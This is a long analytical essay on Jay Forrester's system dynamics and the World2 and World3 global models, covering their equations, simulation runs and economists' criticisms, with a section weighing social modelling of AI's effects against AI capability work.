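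Forrester thought the lag existed because people refuse to accept that a country or a company is a system, which would mean that its members are partly cogs who respond predictably to the forces around them. He pointed out that every presidential candidate since 1970 had promised to reduce the federal deficit, yet it had doubled every four years on average. He concluded that social forces were in control, not presidents. The federal government's surpluses from 1998 to 2001 weaken this example. Skinner's remark is also more of an impression than a measurement, and Socrates would have struggled with the statistics in Sterman's paper.

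Forrester's claim that understanding of society has lagged behind technology is plausible, and the methods used in the two fields do differ. Engineers planning a new type of chemical plant simulate it and then build a small pilot plant. Forrester noted that the United States had deregulated its banks in the 1980s without doing anything equivalent. If understanding society is a frontier, more effort should bring large returns, but he showed only that the need was great. Progress may have been slow because the subject is neglected or because it is hard. In the revised version of his 1971 essay, he expected rapid advances over the next 50 years. In the anniversary interview, he compared system dynamics with engineering in the 1860s and thought it would take at least another 50 years to create a public that understood the big issues.

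### From technology in general to AI

Forrester's essay does not mention AI, and he never ranked social modelling against AI research. Anyone who wants to reach that conclusion from his premises has to add some steps. The argument would go roughly like this:

1. What AI does to a society depends on how people, companies and governments respond to it, and on how those responses feed back on one another.
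2. People misjudge that kind of feedback, and few researchers are working to correct them.
3. A government can use an understanding of the feedback to choose a tax or a law. A more capable AI system, or a better estimate of when one will arrive, leaves it no wiser about which to choose.
4. Work on modelling the feedback is therefore worth more to policy than work on raising AI's capabilities or on dating them.

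The first two steps apply Forrester's general views to a new case. The third and fourth come from later advocates, and the whole argument depends on them.

The third step has some merit. If a finance ministry learned the exact month in which AI would be able to do most office work, it would still not know whether companies would dismiss staff or take on more business, whether lower wages would shrink the payroll taxes that pay for unemployment benefits, or whether voters would demand a ban. If it understood these connections, it could design benefits that adjust automatically, even without knowing the date.

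But dates matter when a remedy takes time. If a retraining programme takes six years to set up, the ministry needs to know whether it has two years or twenty. The connections in the model also depend on speed, because a labour market that can absorb a change over thirty years may break down if the same change takes three. A modeller therefore needs some estimate of AI's progress, and the case for spending more on social modelling is strongest where that estimate is already good enough for the decision at hand. That case applies only to policy, since people also build more capable AI for many other purposes, such as finding new medicines, which a feedback model cannot serve.

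Bowery also argues that social modelling should come first, but he starts from concentrated power. In the proposal he posted in *The Foundation World Model That Might Have Been*, he describes power as a reinforcing loop, since the powerful use their power to get more of it. Interrupting the loop requires knowing how it works, which is a matter for sociology, and he thinks sociologists have poor incentives to find out. He proposed his compression prizes, in three rounds worth $20,000, $200,000 and $2 million, to give them better ones. He expects a public model to weaken concentrated power by existing, because he supposes that powerful people already have private ones. That last step is a guess, and a public model of how power accumulates would be most useful to whoever could afford a staff to run it, who might be the people he wants to restrain.

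Other writers also think the social side deserves more attention, but they don't call for simulation. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large AI models with writing, print and other earlier technologies that let people use information others had gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to see these models primarily as intelligent agents, and that understanding them requires social science. Their historical comparison is useful even to readers who do see AI systems as agents. But it suggests a need for historians and sociologists as much as for computer modellers, so it supports Forrester's diagnosis more than his case for simulation.

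### Can people be modelled when they can read the model?

People, unlike planets, may change what they do when they read a model of themselves. Some will heed a warning and prevent the trouble. In 2005, strategy+business suggested that Forrester's gloomy models might have served society in this way, though it predicted that he would reject the idea as complacent. Others will exploit the model. Bowery, who admires Forrester, complains in *The Foundation World Model That Might Have Been* that Forrester did not allow for people trying to take control of one another.

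Forrester would reply that a system dynamics model already contains people's reactions, because the rules for its flows describe how people respond to changing conditions. Those rules can be surprisingly stable. For example, the players whom Croson and colleagues told the best ordering rule still ignored most of the goods on order. But those players had nothing to gain by outwitting the experimenters, whereas a lobbyist who learns that a government's model is sensitive to one table function has a strong reason to argue for a different curve. Forrester's approach is therefore safer for inventories and housing than for arms races or elections, and much of AI policy concerns companies and countries that are watching one another.

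### Can anyone design a complex system?

In *Magical systems thinking* (Works in Progress, 2025), Ed Bradon rejects the idea of mastering a society by analysis. He argues that complex systems resist attempts to redesign them, and that the ones that work grew out of simple systems that worked. Britain's electric grid began in 1881 with a few lamps connected to a water wheel in Godalming, and thousands of people improved it over decades without anyone designing the finished grid. He contrasts this with ambitious modern schemes such as HealthCare.gov, the American insurance website that was meant to join 36 state marketplaces to data from eight federal agencies, and that locked out millions of users when it opened.

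Bradon accepts that Forrester succeeded with General Electric's appliance factory. He thinks systems analysis works when a system is static and has few parts, and when the analyst can examine it closely and try again after a mistake. He puts the upper limit at roughly a supply chain of four parts under one management. Beyond that, people pursue their own plans and form political blocs, and analysis produces false confidence.

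Forrester agreed with much of this. He himself argued that systems push back, and he compared the effect to a dieter's body, which creates cravings to defend its weight. He also distrusted what is often called "systems thinking", in which people study a diagram of loops and assume they know how the system will behave. He told strategy+business that "there's simply nobody who can do that" without a simulation. Bradon does not show that anyone used Forrester's method to simulate the policies he cites before they were launched, so their failures are not evidence against it. A former student of Forrester's commented beneath the article that Forrester never taught his classes to treat a model's output as a precise forecast.

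Forrester also favoured starting small. He complained that governments and companies redesign whole organisations without running pilot experiments first. The two men differ over how much people can learn from pilots. A trial works well when its effects appear quickly and stay where the trial took place. If Forrester was right about cities, a housing scheme in one district might look like a success for five years, then draw in more people than the district could employ over the next twenty. No trial can show in time what a slow process will do to the whole planet. In such cases someone has to reason about the long run in advance, and a simulation at least lets others examine and criticise that reasoning.

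Bradon's objection still has force where it concerns confidence. Officials who know they are guessing will probably leave themselves a way out, but they may commit themselves if they have a model. Forrester compared a model with the intuition it would replace, but the fairer comparison is with intuition combined with caution and the chance to reverse course. Sterman's experiment does not settle that comparison. His players could change their orders every week and still did ten times worse than a simple rule, but he could check the rule against the game itself, and a legislator cannot do the same with a country.

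### What if technology moves faster than the modeller?

A technology can change a society's structure as well as its numbers, adding new kinds of organisation and removing old ones. If AI were to automate the whole economy within a year or two, as in the AI 2027 story, a model built on this year's interviews would describe a social structure that no longer existed. Some people who worry about AI think that any plan to make institutions wiser would also be overtaken, because large institutions cannot change much in less than about three years.

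Modelling can be quick. Forrester had the basis of his city model after about four months, and his first world model took weeks. An upheaval does not always require new equations, because control can pass from one feedback loop to another within the same model. Passing laws and training people for new jobs will stay slow even if AI is fast. Overshoot is more likely when delays are long relative to the speed of change, so a very fast technology could make models of delay more useful.

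The objection is stronger against Forrester's plan for getting models used. He thought experts could not reverse a major policy by convincing a few people at the top, because no government can do it without public support. He wanted schools to teach system dynamics from kindergarten onward, so that eventually at least a tenth of the public would understand it. He expected this to take a generation or two, since a school would need at least ten years to make the change and its pupils would then have to grow up and reach positions of influence. That timetable might suit a problem like population growth, but it is too slow if the important decisions about AI will be made within the next few years.

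Speed also affects the fourth premise. In 1970 Forrester was confident that "we now do know enough" to make useful models of society, because experienced people could describe how their part of it worked. Nobody has experience of an economy in which machines do most of the thinking. A modeller could ask economists, managers and AI researchers what they expect, but their answers would be guesses, like Forrester's guess at the death rate in a world with 60 times the pollution of 1970. The sensible course would be to draw several different curves and look for policies that do tolerably well under all of them.

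## What do the world models contain, and what did their runs show?

Forrester applied his argument to the whole planet in World2. He sketched the model on the flight home from the Club of Rome's meeting in June 1970, according to American Scientist, and presented a working version to the Club in July at a two-week conference at MIT. World2 is small enough for a reader to trace how it produces each result. World3 is several times larger, but most of its runs also end in overshoot and collapse.

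### What World2 contains

World2 has five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution, and the share of capital that goes to agriculture. The share counts as a stock because it changes gradually. When food runs short, capital takes years to move from industry to farming. WorldDynamics lists 43 equations in all.

The equation for births has the same form as the one for deaths:

births per year = population × normal birth rate × food multiplier × material multiplier × crowding multiplier × pollution multiplier

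Each multiplier is about 1 under the conditions of 1970 and rises or falls as conditions change. The table functions supply these values:

| Change from normal | Births multiplied by | Deaths multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Food per person doubles | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Material living standard doubles | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Crowding doubles | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Pollution reaches 20 times its 1970 level | 0.7 | 2.0 |

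In World2, doubling the food per person raises births by 60 percent and halves deaths. Extra food therefore tends to increase the population, which helps to explain why Forrester wanted to restrain food production. A higher living standard can also speed up population growth. Doubling it cuts births by 15 percent but deaths by 30 percent, so the population grows faster whenever deaths are more than half of births.

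The material living standard depends on capital per person outside agriculture, multiplied by a factor for how easily people can extract resources. That factor is 1 when resources are untouched, 0.85 when three quarters remain, 0.5 when half remain and 0.15 when a quarter remains. Depletion therefore lowers the living standard, which reduces investment, while existing capital keeps wearing out at a constant rate. Pollution per person depends only on capital per person, and doubling that capital triples it.

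Forrester summed up each run in an index of the quality of life:

quality of life = standard value × material multiplier × food multiplier × crowding multiplier × pollution multiplier

Suppose that people become twice as rich, with the same amount of food each, but the world is twice as crowded and ten times as polluted as in 1970. The multipliers are 1.7 for material goods, 1 for food, 0.55 for crowding and 0.85 for pollution. Their product is about 0.8, so the quality-of-life index has fallen by about a fifth. Another person could reasonably mind crowding less and conclude that quality of life had risen. The choice of multipliers has little effect on the rest of the model because the index does not influence births or deaths, although its material and food multipliers do affect how much capital goes to farming.

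### The World2 runs

Each run begins in 1900. Forrester adjusted the model so that its curves passed through the estimated conditions of 1970, then changed one or more of the "normal" rates from that year onward. These are the runs in his 1971 essay:

| Changes made in 1970 | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Resources run down, population stops rising about 2020 and then gradually declines |
| Resource use cut by 75% | Pollution crisis; population peaks about 2030 and falls to one sixth within 20 years |
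| Capital accumulation raised by 20% | Pollution crisis before resources run out |
| Capital accumulation raised by 20%, birth rate halved | Population falls at first, then rises again; pollution crisis at about the same time |
| Capital accumulation raised by 20%, resource use cut by 75% | Population collapse, slightly sooner and more severe |
| The same two changes, with pollution generation also halved | Crisis 20 years later, after population has grown 25% larger |

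The run without changes is the mildest of the six. Scarce resources shrink industry before it can cause a pollution crisis. But the quality of life in this run falls from the 1950s onward, and Forrester suggested that the people of 1970 might be living in a golden age without knowing it.

The run with the halved birth rate is less well known, but it shows more about how the model works. For 30 years there are fewer people, with more food each and a higher standard of living. These improvements then push the population up again. Meanwhile capital grows about as fast as it would have without the cut, and since pollution depends more on capital than on the number of people, the crisis comes at about the same time. Forrester concluded that industrialisation might be a more disturbing force than population. He also suspected that industrialised countries would suffer most in a collapse, but World2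 cannot show this because it treats the world as a single population.

Forrester finally found a combination that avoided disaster. It cut capital investment by 40 percent, the birth rate by 50 percent, pollution generation by 50 percent, resource use by 75 percent and food production by 20 percent, all in 1970. In the model, population levels off, pollution stays near its 1970 level and the quality of life rises by about half. Forrester thought the cuts in pollution and resource use might be the easiest. People would need years of argument to accept less investment and less food. He considered the lower birth rate the most doubtful, because better conditions might remove the incentive to keep it low.

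No run in the essay leaves out one of the five changes, so a reader cannot tell whether the cut in food production was necessary. That matters because it is the change that would most obviously hurt people.

### What World3 added

The Club of Rome offered to sponsor further work, but Forrester preferred to continue on his own. His former student Dennis Meadows assembled a team of 17 people, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the project. The team wanted to know which pattern the world would follow as it neared its limits. A population can level off smoothly, overshoot and settle, or overshoot and collapse, as deer do when they overgraze their range.

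In *The Limits to Growth*, the team compared predicting the world economy's general path with predicting that of a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, even without knowing how high it will go. The comparison makes the task sound easier than it was. People know how a ball moves because they have seen many balls fall, but nobody had seen a world economy reach its limits, so the team had to get the pattern from its own equations.

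World3 has five sectors, for population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution. It has about 150 equations, but only 12 of them are for stocks and 21 for flows. The rest connect the two, and American Scientist considers them the source of most of the model's complexity. They use more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. The main additions to World2 were these:

- **Age groups.** A baby needs about 15 years before it can have children, so a young population keeps growing for up to 70 years after families shrink to the replacement level of about two children.
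- **Family size.** Births depend on how many children people want, how well birth control works and how many children are biologically possible. Rising income reduces the number people want after a delay of a generation or two.
- **Land.** Farmland is a stock. Farmers add to it by clearing new land, and lose it to erosion and to the growth of cities and industry.
- **Services.** Schools, hospitals and similar facilities have their own capital, separate from factories, and affect both births and deaths.
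- **The cost of extraction.** As resources run down, industry must devote more of its capital to obtaining them, which leaves less for new investment.

Some parts are still as crude as in World2, with one world population, one general resource that stands for everything from oil to iron ore, and one class of long-lived pollutants such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides.

The team had good evidence for some of the relationships. Statistics on steel and copper showed that use per person rises steeply with income at first and then barely rises. The average American used about seven times as much of the world's resources as the average person, and the team assumed that other countries would follow the same path. The team based the number of children people want on family planning surveys from 17 countries.

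The team had hardly any global data on how pollution shortens lives. They drew a curve in which pollution at ten times the 1970 level has almost no effect and at a hundred times has a great effect. Forrester's curve had been much harsher. The team tried several curves and reported that the general pattern of the run did not change much. This gives some support to the pattern but does not show that any particular curve is right.

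The equations also contain choices that few readers would notice. World3 multiplies together the effects of food, health services, crowding and pollution on life expectancy, then keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. *American Scientist* points out that adding the effects would have been just as obvious a choice and could have led to very different results. Readers in 1972 could not check these choices. Forrester had printed all of World2 in his book, but *The Limits to Growth* gave only World3's results, according to the software company Wolfram's documentation for a later version. The World3 equations appeared in a separate technical report in 1974.

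### The standard run and the attempts to improve on it

The *standard run* assumes no major change in people's values or in how the economy works. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, close to the real figures. About 95 percent of the resources of 1900 remain in 1970, enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. But industry keeps growing, so the rate of use rises too.

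Industry then needs a growing share of its capital to obtain raw materials. Eventually investment falls below the rate at which machines wear out, and industry starts to shrink. Farming and health care decline with it because they depend on fertiliser, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while, because many people are young and habits change slowly, until hunger and poor health care raise the death rate.

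The graphs in the 1972 book have deliberately vague scales, but the 1974 report gives dates for a run on similar assumptions. In that run, industrial output and food per person peak in about 2015, and population peaks at about 7 billion around 2030. Pollution peaks around 2035 at 11 times its 1970 level.

Doubling the resources delays the decline by less than one might think. If consumption grows by 4 percent a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years, and a 500-year supply lasts only about 16 years longer. In World3 the extra resources allow industry to grow until pollution overwhelms the environment's ability to absorb it. The team then added one technical improvement after another:

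| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Resources doubled; recycling cuts their use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution, with a more sudden fall in population |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of farmland and food |
| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution, after industrial output has quadrupled |
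| Recycling and pollution control as above, with perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later than without birth control |
| All of these together | Soil erosion, scarce resources and pollution at once, before 2100 |

All the new policies start in 1975. Perfect birth control prevents only unwanted births, so population keeps growing as long as people want large families. For some time, the run with all the improvements has a constant population and an average income close to the American level of the day, but it still ends in collapse.

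The team warned readers not to take the collapses literally. World3 assumes that people keep choosing goods, services and family sizes much as they did while the economy was growing, but they would surely behave differently in a catastrophe. The modellers therefore claimed that each run was valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins. The same warning applies to World2, so Forrester's figure of a population falling to one sixth deserves little weight.

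### The stabilised world

When technology alone failed to prevent collapse, the modellers tried deliberately stopping growth. They first set births equal to deaths from 1975 and changed nothing else. Income per person rose very quickly, because capital kept growing while population did not, and then resources ran out. Next they also held industrial capital constant from 1985. This prevented the sudden collapse, but industry slowly declined as resources became scarcer.

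A stable world needed both limits on growth and changes in how people produce and consume. In the most successful run, births equal deaths from 1975 and industrial capital stops growing in 1990. People also recycle, pollute less, look after the soil, make machines that last longer, and spend more on food, education and health than on manufactured goods. The population ends up slightly larger than in the early 1970s, with more than twice as much food per person and an average lifetime of nearly 70 years. Average income is about $1,800 in the money of the time, half the American level but three times the world average.

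Since no government can make births equal deaths overnight, the team ran a more realistic version in which everyone has effective birth control and wants two children on average. The young people of 1975 still have children, so the population levels off at a higher number and people are somewhat poorer, but the result is stable. When the same policies start in 2000 instead, the world is no longer sustainable, and food and resource shortages appear before 2100. The world uses about as many resources during the 25-year delay as it uses in 125 years in the earlier version.

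This comparison is among the more useful results for policy. The two runs use the same equations and policies and differ only in when the policies start, so some errors in the model will affect both alike. The comparison supports acting early even for a reader who doubts the model's dates, though not for one who doubts that resources or pollution will limit growth at all.

### How technology enters the models

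Technology enters World2 as a change in a constant. For example, the amount of resources people use each year is:

resource use = population × normal use per person × material multiplier

In the run that ends in the pollution crisis, the normal use of natural resources per person drops in 1970 to a quarter of its earlier value. World2 has seven constants that the modeller can switch in this way, including those for births, investment and pollution, but nothing inside the model changes them. People in World2 shift capital into farming when food is short, but they don't invent cleaner factories when pollution rises.

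World3 has no single variable for technology either. The team argued that birth control pills, high-yield grain and oil rigs affect such different parts of the world that each must be modelled separately. Some progress is built into the equations. Crop yields rise to as much as seven times the 1900 average as farms use more industrial products, and birth control improves as services expand. Recycling, pollution control and the extra doubling of yields are added as one-off changes in 1975.

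The models treat technical fixes as one-off improvements, and this assumption largely determines their results. If growth continues, a one-off improvement can only postpone a crisis. Pollution in any year equals output multiplied by pollution per unit of output. Suppose output grows by 4 percent a year. If engineers cut pollution per unit to a quarter and then make no more progress, total pollution returns to its old level after about 35 years, because output has quadrupled. If they instead cut pollution per unit by 4 percent every year, total pollution never rises. According to the documentation for Wolfram's *World2*, the model's aim is to demonstrate that physical systems always remain constrained. But the constraint is already in the equations, so the model can only illustrate that claim.

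The team had reasons to think that progress would run out. A beet sugar plant could remove the first 30 percent of its organic waste for less than $1 a pound, but at 95 percent each further pound cost $60. Some pollution, such as waste heat and asbestos from brake linings, is hard to eliminate at any price. The geologist Thomas Lovering had pointed out that extracting metal from ordinary granite would leave at least 2,000 tons of waste for every ton of metal, however cheap energy became. These arguments make it plausible that each process has a limit, but they do not show that engineers will stop at a quarter of the 1970 level or that people cannot replace one process with another.

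The warning about technical fixes is therefore partly an assumption and partly a finding. The modellers assumed that technology cannot keep pace with growth indefinitely. Given that assumption, the simulation has some less obvious results. Removing one limit can bring the next one closer, because industry grows faster in the meantime. Stopping population growth alone does not help, because capital keeps growing.

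Social change enters the models in the same way. The modeller sets births equal to deaths, or reduces the desired family to two children, and everyone in the model complies. A run in which technology fails and restraint succeeds therefore compares a limited technical fix with a social fix that is assumed to work. The team admitted that the model could show only that a stable world was physically possible, not how to reach one. The runs do not show whether it is easier to persuade the world to stop investing or to keep making factories cleaner.

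Forrester had called for models of society, but the world models contain little of it. World3 has no countries, trade, migration or politics, and the team acknowledged that the model could not show the social effects of new technology, which are often the most important. The team's example was the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield grain with fertilisers and pesticides, which World3 would show only as more food. In Mexico, farm output grew by 5 percent a year from 1940 to 1960, and 3 percent of the farms produced four fifths of the increase. During the 1950s, a landless labourer's working year fell from 194 days to 100 and his real income from $68 to $56.

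The team dealt with this gap by suggesting questions to ask before adopting a technology widely: what its physical and social side-effects will be, which social changes it requires and how long they will take, and which limit growth will meet next if it succeeds. World3 can help with the last question and with the physical side-effects, but the rest would need a different model.

### Later versions and Earth4All

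The team updated World3 for *Beyond the Limits* (1992) and *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004), but its structure stayed much the same, and *American Scientist* describes the changes as subtle. The 1992 version had enough resources for about 110 years at the 1990s rate of use, compared with 250 years at the 1970 rate. A doubling of consumption would account for most of that difference.

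The scenarios changed more than the equations did. In the 2004 book, pollution control, resource efficiency and crop yields can improve a little each year once the effort begins, up to a maximum rate, and the improvements take time to spread. This represents technology more fairly than a single jump does, because the outcome depends on whether progress is fast enough. The modellers still choose the maximum rate, so a reader who expects faster progress can reject the conclusion without rejecting the rest of the model.

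Earth4All, the model behind the 2022 book *Earth for All*, is a new model inspired by World3. It has four age groups and calculates births and deaths from average income after a delay. Global warming raises the death rate, whereas World3 had only a general stock of pollution. Its two main scenarios are called Too Little Too Late and Giant Leap. A regional version divides the world into ten regions with the same structure but different numbers, which partly solves the problem of treating the world as a single population. Dawes notes that the role of trade between the regions is less clear. That could matter because trade may let some regions fall behind even while the world as a whole does better.

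Technology remains exogenous in Earth4All. The modellers feed in a general improvement of about 1 percent a year, or a factor of about 1.6 after 50 years. Dawes suggests testing how the results respond to different rates and to sudden advances, perhaps in a single sector. He argues that a machine has to reach a certain standard before it can replace a person, so it overtakes human workers at a particular moment, although the new machines then take time to spread.

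## What did economists and other critics say was wrong with the world models?

Economists and many other specialists attacked *World Dynamics* and *The Limits to Growth* as soon as they appeared. Their attacks mix three complaints. Some critics thought the modellers had used the wrong numbers, which better data could correct. Others thought the equations left out things that matter, such as prices and inventions, which better data would not fix. Still others accused the modellers of presenting an opinion as a scientific result. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the other two.

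### "Measurement without data"

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, reviewed *World Dynamics* in the Economic Journal in 1973 under the title "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". He counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships in World2, and complained that Forrester had taken none of them from "actual data or empirical studies". In an interview printed in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), he said that until somebody tested the model, it might as well describe an ant colony.

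Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the world models, answered him in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018). Bardi pointed out that Forrester had set the model's constants so that its curves passed through real historical values. He also compared Forrester with Newton, who thought of a plausible law of gravitation and then checked that it made the planets move as they do, rather than finding the law by fitting a curve to observations.

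The comparison helps Nordhaus more than Forrester. Astronomers could check Newton's law against every planet and moon. There is only one world economy, and it mostly grew from 1900 to 1970, a pattern that many different models could reproduce. Nordhaus's title is still unfair to World3, whose makers used statistics on metals and surveys of family size, but it fits World2's table functions much better. Forrester's successors have since accepted part of the criticism. Bardi quotes Sterman, who wrote in 2002 that modellers who ignore numerical data or fail to use statistical tools when appropriate are "sloppy and lazy".

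### The birth-rate dispute

Nordhaus's most specific criticism was that Forrester had made population grow faster as people became richer, whereas almost every empirical study had found the opposite. In his review, he plotted birth rates against national income for several countries and drew what he called Forrester's assumption on the same graph, and the two did not match.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus's curve showed the effect of a higher living standard on birth rates in World2 when food, crowding and pollution stay constant. In the real countries he compared it with, those conditions had changed along with income. When they ran the whole model, its birth rates changed with income in roughly the same way as the real ones. Bardi reports that Myrtveit (2005), in *The World Model Controversy*, re-examined the question and agreed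 with them.

They were right about the method, but their reply does not justify the assumption. World2's normal rates are 4 births and 2.8 deaths a year for every 100 people, so the population grows by 1.2 percent. If the material living standard doubles and nothing else changes, births fall to 3.4 and deaths to about 2, so growth rises to 1.4 percent. Growth is still 1.4 percent at five times the 1970 standard. Wealth alone therefore never slows World2's population growth below its 1970 rate. That takes something such as crowding, pollution or hunger. Yet in Canada and Australia, which are rich and thinly populated, fertility fell below the replacement level in the 1970s.

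The whole model can match past birth rates even if this assumption is wrong, because crowding and pollution rose along with income. The error appears when somebody tests a policy that makes people richer without adding to crowding or pollution. In the World2 run with a halved birth rate, better living conditions push the population up again, and that result depends directly on the disputed curves. Nordhaus experimented with a simplified version of World2 in which the population stayed constant or fell slightly, and people in that version became richer than anyone had ever been.

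He wrongly suspected that World3 had the same fault. In World3, people want smaller families as their incomes rise, but only after a long delay.

### How small a change prevents the collapse?

Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) tested how much World3's results depend on its parameters. They changed the parameters by small percentages, first one at a time to find the most sensitive ones, and then several together. Their main finding, as quoted in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019), was that changing three parameters by 10 percent each in 1975 averts the collapse of the world's population. The three parameters are the amount of capital that industry needs to produce a dollar of output a year, the average lifetime of that capital, and the share of industrial output that people consume.

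A change of 10 percent sounds trivial, but all three parameters affect how fast industry grows:

growth rate of capital = (share of output invested ÷ capital needed per unit of output) − (1 ÷ lifetime of capital)

In World3, industry needs $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, capital lasts 14 years, and people consume 43 percent of industrial output. If a third of output goes into new industrial capital, capital grows by about 4 percent a year. If the capital requirement and the share consumed both rise by 10 percent, and the lifetime falls by 10 percent, growth drops to less than 1 percent. If all three change by the same amount in the opposite direction, growth rises to more than 7 percent. Growth is a small difference between two large quantities, investment and wear, so modest changes in either have a large effect on it.

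Vermeulen and de Jongh tried both sets of changes. The set that slows industry is presumably the one that prevented the collapse, since the Meadows team's own stable runs also depended on stopping the growth of industrial capital. If so, the finding does not refute the claim that continued growth leads to collapse. But it weakens the book's statement that a sudden decline was the "most probable" result, because nobody in 1972 knew to within 10 percent how the world's industry would invest over the next century.

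Changing a number in 1975 is also different from having measured it wrongly. If industry had needed 10 percent more capital since 1900, the model would not have reproduced industry's growth up to 1970, and the team would have noticed. Jochaud du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti argue in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* (2021) that Vermeulen and de Jongh's study and others of the period reached some incorrect conclusions because they treated the model's parameters too generically.

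Heath and colleagues ran a fuller test. They rewrote World3 in a modern programming language and gave each parameter a range of plausible values based on the original data. Parameters that rested on intuition or a single source got a standard deviation of 15 to 20 percent, and better-supported ones got a smaller one. They then ran the model a million times, drawing new values for each run.

The results varied widely. The standard deviation of population was 43 percent of its average, and in some runs population peaked above 10 billion, about 3 billion more than in the standard run. But most curves rose and then fell. Population rose slowly throughout in only two of the 100 runs that the researchers plotted.

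This is the best available answer to the complaint about numbers, and it supports the modellers' position that the general pattern deserves more trust than the dates. But Heath and colleagues admit that where data were scarce, they chose essentially arbitrary ranges. They also kept the same equations throughout, so their test cannot show whether different equations would produce a collapse.

### No prices and no inventions

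World2 has no prices, and Nordhaus complained that the people in it behave like lemmings, using up their resources without trying to economise. In a market, a metal becomes more expensive as it becomes scarce, so factories use less of it, mining companies look for more, and engineers look for substitutes. The people in World2 also don't invent anything. Nordhaus cited studies by the economists John Kendrick and Edward Denison, who had found that the output from a given amount of labour, capital and materials had risen by 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century.

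The criticism that World2 lacks prices is strongest against the simulation in which resources run out. Nordhaus conceded that prices cannot protect clean air and water, because nobody owns them, and that governments would have to act instead. Most of the disasters in Forrester's 1971 essay come from pollution, so adding prices to World2 would not prevent them unless the model also had a government that taxed or banned pollution. Nordhaus pointed out that World2 had no political system either.

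A group at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit made the most detailed criticism of the models' equations, in *Models of Doom*, which Cole (1973) edited with three colleagues. They were the first outsiders to see World3's technical documentation. Cassen and Cointe (2022) describe the group's findings in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*, a history of how global models treat technology. The Sussex researchers showed that the way the models handled capital made them typically overshoot and collapse, because nobody in them could adapt to changing circumstances. Like Nordhaus, they found that small changes to the rate of technical progress could remove the collapse. One of the editors, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, wrote that the model needed "an extra variable – man".

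Simple arithmetic shows why the rate of progress matters so much. World3's standard run had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use, or about 60 years if use grows by 4 percent a year. Now suppose that industry keeps growing by 4 percent but engineers reduce the resources needed per unit of output every year:

| Yearly reduction in resources per unit of output | How long a 250-year supply lasts |
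|---|---|
| None | 60 years |
| 2 percent | 90 years |
| 4.4 percent | For ever |

If progress runs at 4.4 percent a year, total use shrinks by 0.4 percent a year, and all future industrial use adds up to no more than 250 years of use at the 1970 rate. Slower progress would be enough if industry also grew more slowly. The critics were therefore right that steady progress can remove a limit, but it has to keep up with growth in every sector that could set one.

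The Meadows team replied in the article "Response to Sussex" that they had sorted technologies into those already in use, those feasible but not yet in use, and those not yet feasible. They built the first two kinds into the model's relationships and left out the third. They were uneasy about staking society's future on inventions that did not yet exist and whose side effects nobody could judge.

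Leaving out technology that has not been invented is sensible when making plans, but it is a poor way to describe the future. A government should not spend its savings in the hope of an invention. But a modeller who followed this rule in 1900 would have left out synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which now feeds a large part of humanity, because Fritz Haber had not yet found a way to make it. Leaving out future inventions means assuming that there won't be any, just as leaving the pollution curve out of World2 would have meant assuming that pollution is harmless. The *Limits to Growth* team could have tested a range of rates of progress and reported how fast progress had to be to prevent collapse. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* did something like this in 2004.

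The Sussex group may have put too much faith in people's ability to adapt. They objected that combining all pollutants in one stock drew attention away from urgent local problems that people could still solve. Other critics expected local pollution to make voters angry enough to force a clean-up. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, a survey of the early debate, noted that the critics never explained why they ignored the time societies take to recognise a problem. People tend to act against smog because they can see and smell it, but they react much more slowly to a pollutant that builds up for decades before it does obvious harm, the case that worried the modellers most.

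### Nordhaus returns

When the Meadows team published *Beyond the Limits*, Nordhaus went back to the subject. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, found only seven changes to World3, including a new option to invest in pollution control, and called the new version virtually identical to the old one. This time he asked which assumptions are enough to doom an economy. He found four "lethal conditions", all of which World3 satisfied:

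| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Natural resources are essential and keep running down | Output eventually shrinks as fast as the use of resources does |
| Land is essential for growing food | Total output stops growing, so income per person falls as population rises |
| Population grows whenever income rises | Most people end up at the level of bare subsistence |
| Pollution builds up in proportion to output, and becomes catastrophic above some level | Output can never exceed a fixed maximum |

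An input is "essential" if each unit of output always requires some minimum amount of it, however much of everything else is available. All four conditions are lethal only without technical progress of the right kind. In one of their tests the modellers doubled the stock of resources, which leaves every condition in place. Nordhaus compared such tests to a magician putting dead rabbits into a hat and then pulling dead rabbits out.

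He then showed how easily the conclusion reverses. He assumed that labour accounts for 60 percent of the value of output, capital for 20 percent, and land and resources for 10 percent each. Population grows by 1 percent a year, and the use of resources falls by 0.5 percent a year as they run down. Income per person then rises as long as:

technical progress > 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

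The 0.2 is the combined share of land and resources, and the 0.1 is the share of resources alone. Progress in developed countries had historically been 1 to 2 percent a year, several times what the economy needs.

Nordhaus's calculation is easier to follow and check than World3. But it leaves out pollution, and it rules out a resource limit by assuming that other inputs can always replace resources, just as the Meadows team's equations build a limit in. With a resource share of 10 percent, an economy that loses 99 percent of its resources still produces 63 percent as much as before, which is hard to believe of an economy that needs steel and fertiliser.

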